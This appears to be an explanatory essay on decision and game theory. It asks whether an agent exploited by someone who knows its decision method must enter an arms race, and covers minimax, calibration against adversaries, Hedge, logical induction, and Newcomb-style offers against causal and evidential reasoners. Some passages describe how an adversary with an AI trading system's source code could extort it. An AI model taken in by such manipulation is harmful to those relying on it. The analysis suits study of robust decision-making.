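# Does the cost of being exploited force an arms race between a reasoner and a manipulator?

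## What is the arms-race argument?

The arms-race argument concerns agents who try to profit from how another agent makes decisions. In rough outline, the argument is that anyone who knows how you reach your decisions can arrange matters so that you decide in their favour. Being exploited leaves you worse off, so you will change your method. They will then study the new method, and the contest will go on without end. People make versions of this argument about fraud, spam, advertising and bargaining. The tools for checking it come from decision theory, which studies what an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

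A short version of the argument appeared in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong about Pascal's mugging. In this problem, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of honesty seems to justify paying. One commenter suggested that people escape the mugging because they recognise scams, and that an AI could learn to do the same. A second commenter objected that someone who rejects every offer that looks like a scam will also reject some good ones, as in an old television show where a man dressed as a tramp offered passers-by $20 and everyone ignored him.

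The second commenter granted that blunt rejection is the safest policy for anyone who cannot evaluate an offer or does not want to spend the effort. A more capable agent might do better. If it reasons reliably and has real evidence about the world, it becomes harder to fool, "even by a scam artist far smarter than me", as it gets better at weighing that evidence.

The first commenter disagreed, arguing that a scam artist who knows only your method of coming to conclusions can probably exploit you, depending on how clever he is, "and then it becomes an arms race". This commenter guessed that careful evaluation is still pattern-matching, only deeper and more complex. The second commenter answered that the conclusion does follow if that guess is true.

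### The terms, at a refund desk

In a simple example, a shop refunds £20 for faulty kettles. Most people who claim a refund have a kettle that left the factory faulty, but a few dropped theirs. The clerk can pay at once or open the kettle first, which costs the shop £2 in time and always exposes a false claim. A fraudster gains £20 if the clerk pays, but if exposed must pay a £10 fine, which goes to the town, not the shop.

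The shop is the *reasoner*, the agent whose way of deciding is the target. The fraudster is the *manipulator*, an agent who chooses what evidence, offers or threats the reasoner receives in order to profit from the reasoner's choices. The shop's *decision method* is the whole rule that determines what the clerk does given what the clerk observes, including any random choices the clerk makes. Game theorists call this a strategy, which the survey *Information Security Games* (2021) defines as an algorithm for playing the game.

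A *best response* is the action that does best against a given strategy of the other side. The fraudster's best response is to file false claims if the clerk pays everyone, and to stay at home if the clerk opens every kettle. The shop can also use a *mixed strategy*, a rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities, such as opening two kettles in three at random. With that rule, a false claim brings in £20 one time in three and loses £10 two times in three, so the fraudster's average gain is zero.

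An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own alone. At this desk, the equilibrium is for the shop to open two kettles in three and for one claim in ten to be false. The fraudsters can't gain by filing more or fewer false claims, since each earns them nothing on average. The shop can't gain by checking more or less, since a check costs £2 and saves a tenth of £20 on average, which is also £2. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may mix.

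*Commitment* means binding oneself to a strategy before the other side acts, even if following it later goes against one's interests. Suppose the shop signs a contract with an outside inspector who will open 70 per cent of the kettles whatever happens. A false claim now loses a fraudster £1 on average, so the fraudsters stay away. Each check then wastes £2 because every claim is true, and the shop would stop checking if the contract allowed it.

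*Opacity* means keeping the decision method, or part of it, hidden from the manipulator. The shop uses opacity if it checks some share of the kettles and keeps that share secret.

### Four premises

The 2013 reply is a few sentences long and its author hedged it, so any reconstruction will be firmer than the original. To get from "he knows your method" to a contest without end, though, the argument needs something like this:

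1. Knowing the reasoner's method is enough for the manipulator to find a profitable manipulation.
2. The loss makes the reasoner change its method.
3. The manipulator can beat every new method in turn.
4. Neither side ever does better by stopping.

Take away any one of the four and the contest can end, or never begin.

Suppose that a manipulator cannot exploit a reasoner just by knowing its method. Another commenter in the same discussion gave the example of an email from a Nigerian prince who promises a very large reward for an advance of $5. The prince moves second and gains nothing by paying out once he has the money, so the right answer is to refuse, however large the promised reward. A person could publish this rule, and a fraudster who read it would learn that doubling the promise does no good. The rule also turns away any honest prince who happens to write (someone objected that "very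 unlikely" is not the same as "impossible"), but the fraudster gains nothing from the reasoner's missed opportunity.

Many clever people seem to live by a looser version of the same rule. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) reports that its author has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, or met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. Someone who declines to act on clever arguments is hard to exploit with them, and telling the arguer about this policy does not obviously make that person easier to exploit.

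If the loss does not make the reasoner change, the manipulator takes the same sum every year and no arms race begins.

The contest may run for several rounds, but it stops if the reasoner finds a method that the manipulator cannot beat. Whether such a method exists can depend on whether methods may be random. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) uses this game to introduce mixed strategies. If the players have only two deterministic strategies, heads or tails, the game has no equilibrium, because an opponent who predicts either choice can beat it. Once the players may choose at random, an equilibrium exists. So the claim that every method can be beaten is true of this game only if methods must be predictable. The commenter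 who wrote of an arms race did not say whether he meant only predictable methods, and the argument is much weaker if he did.

Finally, a manipulator who could win every round may still have reason to give up. If a receipt that would fool the clerk costs £25 to forge, nobody will forge one for a £20 refund, even though the shop's method can be beaten.

The loss from exploitation, which is supposed to drive the whole process, bears directly on only one of these premises, that the loss makes the reasoner change, and does not fully establish even that one. Suppose the shop pays every claim without looking, and in a year it handles 1,000 honest claims and only 50 false ones, because the town has a limited number of fraudsters. It loses £1,000. Opening every kettle would cost £2,000 even after the fraudsters had given up. Opening two in three, the smallest share that makes fraud unprofitable, would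 cost about £1,330. Since both cost more than the fraud does, the shop does best to accept the loss.

The loss leads the reasoner to change methods only if the reasoner notices it, has another method available, and would save more by switching than the switch costs. None of these conditions follows from the fact that exploitation is harmful. Nobody can tell from the size of the shop's loss whether the next method will have a weakness, or how much it will cost the fraudster to find it.

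### Rule, inputs and draw

The first commenter's phrase was "your method of coming to your conclusions", and a manipulator might know several different things that answer to it.

One thing the fraudster can know is the clerk's rule, which is to open two kettles in three. Knowing it doesn't help him, because a false claim still gains him zero on average. This follows from a general result about two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, one player can guarantee an expected gain of at least a certain amount, and the other can guarantee an expected loss of at most the same amount, even if each knows the other's strategy. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, call this the central theorem of the subject. *Problems of search and pursuit of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023), which applies such games to the pursuit of drones, concludes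 that at equilibrium each player can tell the opponent its strategy without giving the opponent any additional advantage.

The refund desk is not zero-sum, because the clerk's time costs the shop money that no fraudster receives, so the guarantee does not fully apply. A fraudster who earns nothing either way could file extra claims out of spite, and the shop would lose money handling them.

The manipulator might also know the draw, meaning how the dice have come out on this occasion. A fraudster who can tell when the clerk will not open the next kettle can step up to the desk then and collect £20 every time. In matching pennies, a player who knows which side the other has chosen wins. A mixed strategy whose draws leak is therefore no better than a predictable one. The usual definition of equilibrium assumes that each player fully knows the others' strategies, so it allows for disclosure of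 the rule but not of the draw.

A manipulator may also know the inputs, which are whatever the rule takes as evidence. Suppose the clerk pays at once if the customer's name appears in the sales records. A fraudster who has seen the records knows which names to give. There is no sharp line between knowing the inputs and controlling them, and the second commenter conceded that a scam artist could make an agent believe anything if he could replace everything it sees with a simulated world or alter its mind directly.

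That concession has nothing to do with whether the rule is secret. The two commenters seem to have misunderstood each other here, one thinking about the quality of the reasoner's evidence and the other about who knows how the reasoner uses it, so both could be right. A fraudster may know that the clerk opens every kettle and looks for a factory fault, but he still has to produce a kettle with one, which gets harder as the clerk gets better at telling a factory fault from a dent.

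### Escalation, cycling and stalemate

People use the phrase "arms race" for at least three different outcomes, and the difference matters to anyone who has to pay for one.

An arms race, in the strict sense, is a contest in which each side's improvement makes further spending worthwhile for the other, and neither reaches a point where it would stop. Suppose fraudsters buy a printer to forge receipts, and the shop they target buys a scanner that detects the forgeries. The old printer is now useless, so the fraudsters buy a better one, and so on. Both sides keep spending more, but neither ends up much better off against the other than when they started.

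Cycling looks similar to an arms race but takes fewer resources. The clerk opens every kettle, and the fraudsters stay away. After a few months the manager notices that the clerk never finds anything and cancels the checks. The fraudsters come back, and the checks resume. Nobody has bought anything new, and the losses rise and fall within the same limits. Two players of matching pennies go back and forth between heads and tails in the same way if they make predictable choices and revise them after each loss. All four premises hold for them: a known choice loses, the loser changes, the new choice loses in turn, and whoever has just lost always does better by switching. Their contest never ends, but neither player needs more resources to continue. The premises therefore imply an endless contest, but escalation requires the further assumption that each round takes more resources than the last.

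The remaining outcome is a stable level of attack and defence. At the refund desk, this is the equilibrium, where the shop opens two kettles in three and one claim in ten is false. Fraud and checks both continue year after year, costing the shop £2 a claim. Neither side has any reason to do more than it did last year, although an onlooker who saw both hard at work might mistake this for an arms race.

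Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, puzzled over a case of this kind in works from 1928 and 1935. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes is on a train to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. Each must decide whether to get off at Dover or earlier, at Canterbury, without knowing what the other will do. Holmes can escape to the Continent from Dover. Moriarty will expect that, so Holmes should prefer Canterbury. But Moriarty may expect that too, and the two can go on trying to outguess each other without end.

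In 1944 Morgenstern and John von Neumann ended the chain with a mixed strategy. They gave Moriarty 100 points if the two men meet on the same platform, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off alone at Canterbury. In the solution, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4. They meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is why Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* calls Holmes "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria. Moriarty scores 40 on average at either station, so knowing Holmes's probabilities would not help him choose between them, and Holmes cannot lower that average by reasoning further.

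## Can a decision method be public and still safe?

The case of Holmes and Moriarty is a counterexample to the first premise of the arms-race argument, that a manipulator who knows the reasoner's method can profit from it. Moriarty gains nothing by learning Holmes's probabilities. A theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that in every finite two-person zero-sum game, each player has a method that the opponent gains nothing by learning. An example with smaller numbers shows how to find one.

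### A checker and a forger

A checker receives two documents, A and B, and has time to inspect only one. A forger has falsified one of them. If the checker inspects the false document, nobody loses anything. Otherwise, the checker loses 3 if the false document is A and 1 if it is B, and the forger gains the same amount.

If the checker always inspects A, a forger who knows this will falsify B, and the checker loses 1 every time. If the checker always inspects B, the forger will falsify A, and the checker loses 3 every time. If the checker tosses a fair coin to decide which to inspect, the forger does best to falsify A, which gets through half the time, so the checker loses 1.5 on average.

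The checker can do better by making the forger indifferent between the two documents. If the checker inspects A with probability p, the average loss is 3(1 − p) when the forger falsifies A and p when the forger falsifies B. These are equal at p = 3/4, where the average loss is 0.75 whichever document the forger picks. The checker could publish this rule, and a forger who had read it would do no better than one who hadn't, so the first premise is false for this checker.

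No other rule does better against a well-informed forger. Suppose the forger falsifies A one time in four and B three times in four. A checker who inspects A loses 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 on average, and a checker who inspects B loses 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. The forger can therefore guarantee an average gain of 0.75, and the checker can keep the average loss to no more than that. This amount is called the *value* of the game.

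Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that the two guarantees meet in every two-person zero-sum game where each player has finitely many pure strategies, meaning strategies with no randomness. Write L(x, y) for the reasoner's average loss when the reasoner uses the mixed strategy x and the manipulator uses y. Then

min over x of [max over y of L(x, y)] = max over y of [min over x of L(x, y)] = v,

where v is the value. On the left, the reasoner picks a rule first and the manipulator replies in full knowledge of it. On the right, the manipulator goes first. Since the two sides are equal, a reasoner with the right rule loses nothing by revealing it.

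The same quantities give a measure of how bad it is for a manipulator to know a particular rule. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), a paper on algorithms for solving games, defines the *exploitability* of a strategy as the difference between the value of the game and the strategy's worst-case payoff. In terms of losses,

exploitability of x = [max over y of L(x, y)] − v.

| Checker's rule | Average loss if A is false | Average loss if B is false | Worst case | Exploitability |
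|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always inspect B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Inspect each half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Inspect A three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A checker with an exploitability of zero still loses 0.75 to the forger each time, but none of that loss comes from the forger knowing the rule. Randomising protects the checker only if the probabilities are right. Tossing a fair coin is three times as exploitable as always inspecting A, even though always inspecting A is completely predictable.

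A good record against particular opponents is weak evidence of low exploitability. Suppose the only forger always targets the more valuable document, A. Always inspecting A then loses nothing and looks like the best rule in the table, until a forger who has studied the rule appears. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability for this reason, since tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle players that exploit those opponents' peculiar flaws but are just as exploitable themselves. In the terms of *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021), always inspecting A has a *gain* of 0.75 against the first forger, because it beats the value of the game by that much. It is only 0.25-*safe*, because a better forger can push it 0.25 below the value.

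### Forecasting against an adversary

The checker knows what each forgery costs and has only two options. Most reasoners also learn from what they see, and a manipulator who knows how they learn might feed them a misleading history. The minimax theorem applies here too, and *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) states it in a form that makes this easier to see. If the reasoner has a reply to every mixed strategy of the manipulator that does well enough, then it has a single mixed strategy that does that well against all of them.

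Inferences of this form usually fail. Every child has a mother, as Hart points out, but there is no mother of all children. The step is valid in these games because each side has finitely many pure strategies and may mix them, and it fails without either condition. Matching pennies without mixing is one counterexample. Another is a game in which whoever names the higher integer wins: any given opponent is beatable by naming a large enough number, but no way of choosing numbers does well against everyone. A mugger who can always promise more is not playing a finite game either, so the theorem does not guarantee that a safe reply to him exists. (Refusing to pay happens to be one.)

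Hart applies the theorem to weather forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. The calibration error is the average distance between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days it was given, weighted by how often each forecast is used. Suppose an adversary, the rainmaker, controls the weather and wants this error to be large.

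The rainmaker can defeat any deterministic forecasting rule by working out each day's forecast in advance and making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, credit Dawid and Oakes, who both published in 1985, with the result that no deterministic procedure is calibrated.

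Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated even against an opponent who controls the weather, as long as the opponent must choose each day's weather before seeing that day's forecast. The opponent may know the forecaster's procedure, including its probabilities, and every past forecast. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper without review, saying the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the technical report.

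In Hart's proof, suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, and so knows the probability of rain each day given the history so far. The forecaster rounds this probability to the nearest of N evenly spaced values and announces it. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N). The rest of the error comes from chance differences between the actual and expected number of rainy days. These differences average out over time, and after N³ days they add at most another 1/(2N) to the expected error. So for any given rainmaker there is a forecaster whose expected error is at most 1/N. By the minimax theorem, a single randomised procedure can then achieve this against every rainmaker. With N = 10, the expected error is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days. Reducing that bound to one percentage point by this argument takes a million days.

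This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to foresee anything. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, show that calibration comes from choosing forecasts so that today's error tends to offset earlier ones, and suggest "backcasting" as a better name for it. The rainmaker can still make the weather as hard to predict as a coin toss without spoiling the forecaster's record.

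### Learning which document to inspect

A similar guarantee exists for choosing actions. Suppose the checker and the forger meet every day, and each evening the checker learns which document was false and how much each choice would have lost. The checker does not know the game's solution and wants to learn from these losses.

Deterministic learning fails here for the same reason as deterministic forecasting. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the general result for a learner who picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and takes a loss between 0 and 1 each time. An adversary who knows a deterministic learner's rule can put the full loss on whichever action the learner will pick next. The learner then loses T in total, although sticking to the best single action would have lost at most T/K. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the learner loses 1,000, while sticking to the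 better action would have lost at most 500.

The standard remedy is a randomised method called *Hedge*. The learner starts by giving every action the same weight. In each round, it picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and then multiplies each action's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number called the learning rate. Actions that keep losing gradually become less likely to be picked, and no single round can change the probabilities much.

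The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus what the best single action would have lost over the same rounds. A simple proof in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) bounds Hedge's expected regret by (ln K)/η + ηT/2. The first term is large when η is small, because the learner is slow to drop bad actions, and the second is large when η is large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best choice of η gives a bound of √(2T ln K). A more careful analysis halves this bound. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) sets η = √(8 ln K / T) and gives √((T/2) ln K).

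For two actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is √(500 × 0.693), or about 18.6, while the unlucky deterministic learner has a regret of at least 500. The bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds. After 100,000 rounds it is 186, which is less than 0.002 a round. It grows even more slowly with the number of actions. With 1,000 actions instead of two, the bound over 1,000 rounds is about 59.

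Hedge's average regret shrinks towards zero even if the adversary knows the method and is adaptive. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes an adaptive adversary as one who can respond to the results of the learner's past random choices but not to the current one.

For the checker, losses run up to 3, so the regret bound is three times as large, about 177 over 10,000 days, or 0.018 a day. Whatever the forger did in that time, either always inspecting A or always inspecting B would have lost at most 0.75 a day. If A was false at least a quarter of the time, always inspecting A loses at most 0.75 a day, and if not, always inspecting B loses less than that. A checker who runs Hedge without knowing the minimax theorem expects to lose no more than about 0.77 a day, even if the forger has a copy of the program. But regret compares the learner only with fixed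 actions, and a patient manipulator can still take advantage of some learners whose regret is low.

### Continuity in place of randomness

The forecaster and the checker both need private dice, but a public method can also be safe without them. Foster and Hart's work on smooth calibration treats nearby forecasts as the same, so days with forecasts of 49.99 and 50.01 per cent go into one group. They prove that a deterministic forecaster can keep this smoothed error small against any rainmaker, including one who sees each forecast before deciding on the weather. If the rainmaker makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, the forecaster can announce 50.01 per cent on odd days and 49.99 per cent on even days. It then rains every second day, which matches forecasts that were all close to 50 per cent.

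Whether this helps depends on how people use the forecasts. Even though the forecasts are smoothly calibrated, someone who carries an umbrella exactly when the forecast is 50 per cent or more will carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. Foster and Hart have in mind users whose behaviour changes gradually with the forecast, for instance by choosing at random when it is near the borderline. Such a person would be right about half the time, but in this case the user has to randomise instead of the forecaster.

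*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses continuity to protect a reasoner who is uncertain about logic and mathematics. Such a reasoner may know how to compute a distant digit of π but lack the time to do it. The paper treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50 per cent, anyone may buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true.

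The manipulators are traders. A trader exploits the reasoner if, judging by what has been proved so far, the trader's possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains don't. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and never learns. Once the proof arrives, a trader who buys one share a day makes 50 cents on each share, so its gains grow without limit. A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if it isn't exploited by any trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time (a usual standard for "reasonably fast"). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion.

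The difficult case is a sentence about the reasoner's own prices, such as "this sentence is true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share in it pays a dollar, so traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the share pays nothing, so they should sell. Like the rainmaker, a trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents wins at any price the reasoner could name.

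To deal with this, Garrabrant and colleagues allow only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. Suppose a trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and moves smoothly from buying to selling in between. At some price between those two, the trader does nothing, and the reasoner can set that price. With many sentences, the reasoner uses a rule that takes any list of prices, raises the price of whatever the trader would buy, and lowers the price of whatever the trader would sell, keeping every price between zero and a dollar. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, so it can't make money however the sentences turn out. The full algorithm merges all the fast traders, each on a limited budget, into one trader, then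 approximates such prices for that trader.

When each sentence in a long series states that its own price is below 80 cents, the reasoner's prices settle so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell which side each will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues describe continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can see the prices, and the theorem doesn't cover a trader who could react to the last decimal place. Although the reasoner doesn't randomize, the manipulator still can't see the last decimals, which in that respect serve the same purpose as the checker's dice.

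The protection is also limited. Traders can't make unlimited gains from a limited stake, but they can make finite ones, and the criterion sets no common ceiling on them. The result covers only traders with limited computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and may take a very long time to reach good beliefs. It also produces probabilities, not decisions, so someone would still have to devise a method for acting on them.

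### Limits of the guarantee

As at the refund desk, a mixed strategy stops protecting the reasoner once its draws leak, and it can then do worse than a predictable rule. Suppose the checker inspects A three times in four but draws up the week's schedule on Sunday, and the forger sees it. The forger then slips a false B past the checker three times in four and a false A once in four, so the average loss is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. That is twice the value of the game and more than the loss of 1 from always inspecting A. If the draws will leak, the checker should inspect A every day, but it is better to draw only after the documents have arrived.

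Finding the safe strategy can also be hard. The checker's strategy took one line of algebra to find, but the forecaster's strategy in Hart's argument must specify what to announce after every possible history of weather and forecasts. With ten possible forecasts, there are 20⁹ histories before the tenth day, or about 512 billion. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024), which uses the same kind of argument for a different measure of error, notes that the number of deterministic strategies is finite but doubly exponential. Hart's proof shows that a calibrated procedure exists without constructing one. Others have since found simple procedures for the weather problem, but there is no guarantee that simple procedures can be found for other problems.

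Even checking whether a method is safe can be difficult. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that computing a method's exploitability requires first computing a best response to it, which can itself be hard. For large games, *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training a program to find an approximate best response. If the trained attacker wins, the method is exploitable by at least the amount it won, but if it fails, a better attacker might still succeed.

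A safe strategy may also guarantee very little. The theorem identifies the best worst-case result, which can still be bad, as it was for Holmes. The checker loses 0.75 whether the forger is clever or foolish, because the mixture that makes the forger's choice irrelevant also stops the checker from profiting from the forger's mistakes. A reasoner who mostly meets foolish opponents may sensibly accept some exploitability in order to profit from their mistakes.

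Finally, the theorem assumes that the two sides' interests are strictly opposed. A reasoner who minimises the worst-case loss keeps that guarantee whatever the other side wants, because it depends only on the reasoner's own losses. Outside two-person zero-sum games, however, the rule with the best guarantee and the equilibrium rule can differ, and *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on game-playing programs, describes the theoretical guarantee of equilibrium play there as less meaningful. At the refund desk, the equilibrium rule was to open two kettles in three. If every claim were false, that rule would cost the shop 2/3 × £2 + 1/3 × £20 = £8 a claim, whereas opening every kettle never costs more than £2 a claim. But fraudsters want money and dislike fines, so the contract to open 70 per cent of the kettles is enough, and it costs only £1.40 a claim. Opening every kettle would cost 60p a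 claim more, to protect the shop from an opponent whose only aim is to maximise its losses, which these fraudsters are not.

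## Which decision theories lose to someone who knows them?

The checker's mixture of inspections is safe, but it solves only one contest. Philosophers usually look for a general rule for choosing the rational action given any set of beliefs and aims. Four well-known rules of this kind lose to a manipulator who knows the reasoner follows them, and in three of the four cases the manipulator never lies.

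Two of these rules, causal and evidential decision theory, differ in a single term of a formula. Suppose the result of an action a also depends on some state of the world s that the action cannot change, and write u(a, s) for how good the result is. *Evidential decision theory* picks the action with the highest

V(a) = sum over s of P(s | a) × u(a, s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the reasoner takes action a. *Causal decision theory* picks the action with the highest

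U(a) = sum over s of P(s) × u(a, s).

An evidential reasoner judges an action by how good the news would be if it learned that it had taken the action, while a causal reasoner considers only what the action would cause, not what it merely indicates.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated since 1969. A predictor offers you an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. It has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) works out the case of a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time. The expected payoff given each choice is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so an evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box. A causal reasoner takes both, because that brings in $1,000 more whatever the opaque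 box already holds. The predictor gives money away in either case, so it isn't a manipulator.

### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who profits by predicting a buyer's choice. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Before the buyer chooses, the seller predicts the choice and puts $3 in each box he expects the buyer to leave, so both boxes hold $3 if he expects no sale. The buyer knows all this and knows that the seller is right 75 per cent of the time.

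Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or of box 2, and p₀ the probability that he predicted no purchase. Box 1 is empty only if the seller predicted box 1, so a buyer who reasons causally values box 1 at 3(1 − p₁) dollars and, likewise, box 2 at 3(1 − p₂) dollars. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the two values add up to 3(1 + p₀), which is at least $3. At least one box is therefore worth $1.50 or more to the buyer. That box costs $1, so the buyer buys it and expects to gain at least 50 cents.

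The seller correctly predicts three in four purchases and leaves those boxes empty. The other boxes sold hold $3 each, so he hands over 75 cents on average for each $1 he takes in and gains 25 cents a sale. He would profit at any accuracy above two-thirds. Assuming it buys a given box, an evidential reasoner values that box at 75 cents, so it doesn't pay $1 for it.

A seller who knows that the buyer is a causal reasoner can infer only that the buyer will buy a box. To profit, the seller must also predict which box, and that choice depends on the buyer's probabilities as well as the decision rule.

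Experience doesn't help the buyer much. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a similar game with no entry price, in which the predictor puts a $1 loss in the box it expects the agent to pick and a $3 gain in the other. A causal reasoner keeps volunteering to play and loses every time. Suppose it has picked each box in half of the past 100 rounds. It has lost $100, but each box held the $3 in half of those rounds, so it expects to gain $1 on average from either box and plays on. Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend their offer into a *diachronic Dutch book*, a series of choices at different times that together guarantee a loss.

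The obvious defence is to toss a coin. If the seller has to fill the boxes before the toss and cannot foresee the result, the chosen box is empty at most half the time. The buyer then gains at least 50 cents a round on average, so the seller does best to withdraw the offer. Neal points out that the scenario therefore has to prohibit randomising somehow. He regards a similar ban in Newcomb's problem as unmotivated, and compares it to a rule that the predictor will leave the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

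Tossing a coin to choose between the boxes helps the buyer, but causal decision theory never gives the buyer a positive reason to prefer it. For any fixed p₁ and p₂, the toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better box is worth. The theory therefore permits the toss only when the boxes look equally good.

Neal also questions whether such a predictor could exist. A causal buyer who leans towards box 1 should suspect that the seller predicted box 1, which makes box 2 look better, but leaning towards box 2 then makes box 1 look better for the same reason. Neal studies this instability in a related puzzle, where a participant chooses one box or two and then has to bet on whether the predictor was right. He imagines a button that switches the participant's tentative choice, and a timer that runs out at an unknown moment. Each press makes the other choice look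 better, so the participant keeps pressing until the timer runs out. The final choice depends on exactly when that happens, so it is effectively random, even though the participant never decided to randomise. Predicting it would take a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, including distractions such as dinner or an uncomfortable chair.

If Neal is right, forbidding randomisation in his puzzle amounts to forbidding causal reasoning. He leaves open whether the argument carries over to the adversarial offer. That seems plausible for a person who deliberates in this restless way, but much less so for a buyer who ends deliberation by a fixed routine. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller with a copy can run it to see which box it picks. The adversarial offer therefore threatens causal reasoners whose choices are predictable, and randomising privately is enough to remove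 the danger.

### The blackmail letter

A different manipulator can exploit evidential reasoners. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example called Evidential Blackmail, in which the victim is an AI system that trades shares. The system thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the system's source code and can predict its reactions perfectly. He also knows whether there is a scandal.

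The researcher sends a letter in only two situations. Either there is no scandal and he predicts that the system will pay him, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. In the letter, he explains this rule and asks for $100 million, but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

Once the letter has arrived, an evidential reasoner works out that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is the better news, so it pays. But the payment has no effect on the scandal, which has either happened or not. The cost of this way of reasoning shows up in the average over both possibilities:

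| Agent's policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | Gets the letter, loses $100 million | Gets no letter, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuses | Gets no letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Payers and refusers suffer the same number of scandals, but payers lose $99.6 million more on average. A causal reasoner refuses. If q is its probability of a scandal after reading the letter, paying costs 100 + 150q million dollars and refusing costs 150q, so refusing is better whatever q is. (Causal reasoners do give in to an ordinary threat, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a second blackmailer, who can cause the damage himself.)

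In an older problem of this kind, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that you shouldn't smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Defenders of the theory reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that a person who has already noticed an urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by giving in to it. Another proposal, ratification, is to choose only what you would still endorse after learning that you had chosen it. Casper argues that neither defence works against the letter. The letter makes the link between paying and the absence of a scandal perfect, so self-knowledge can't weaken it, and an evidential reasoner who learned that it was going to pay would still endorse paying.

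The perfect link matters more than it may seem. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly with probability R, whatever the system does. For a system that receives the letter and refuses, the probability of a scandal is

0.004R / [0.004R + 0.996(1 − R)].

With R at 99 per cent, this probability is about 28 per cent, so refusing costs about $43 million on average and even an evidential reasoner refuses. The letter works only if the probability reaches about two-thirds, which requires R to be about 99.8 per cent. The seller of boxes needs to be right only two times in three, but the blackmailer needs much more accuracy because a scandal is so unlikely. If a scandal had an even chance of happening, he would need to be right only a little more than five times in six.

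The blackmailer must know the agent's decision rule, predict its output almost perfectly, find out whether there is a scandal, and have a reputation for honesty. The agent's best reply is to refuse to pay whenever it receives such a letter. The blackmailer can then send the letter only when there really is a scandal, and he never earns anything from it.

### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugger doesn't need to predict anything so precisely. He needs only a number, which the victim may be willing to tell him.

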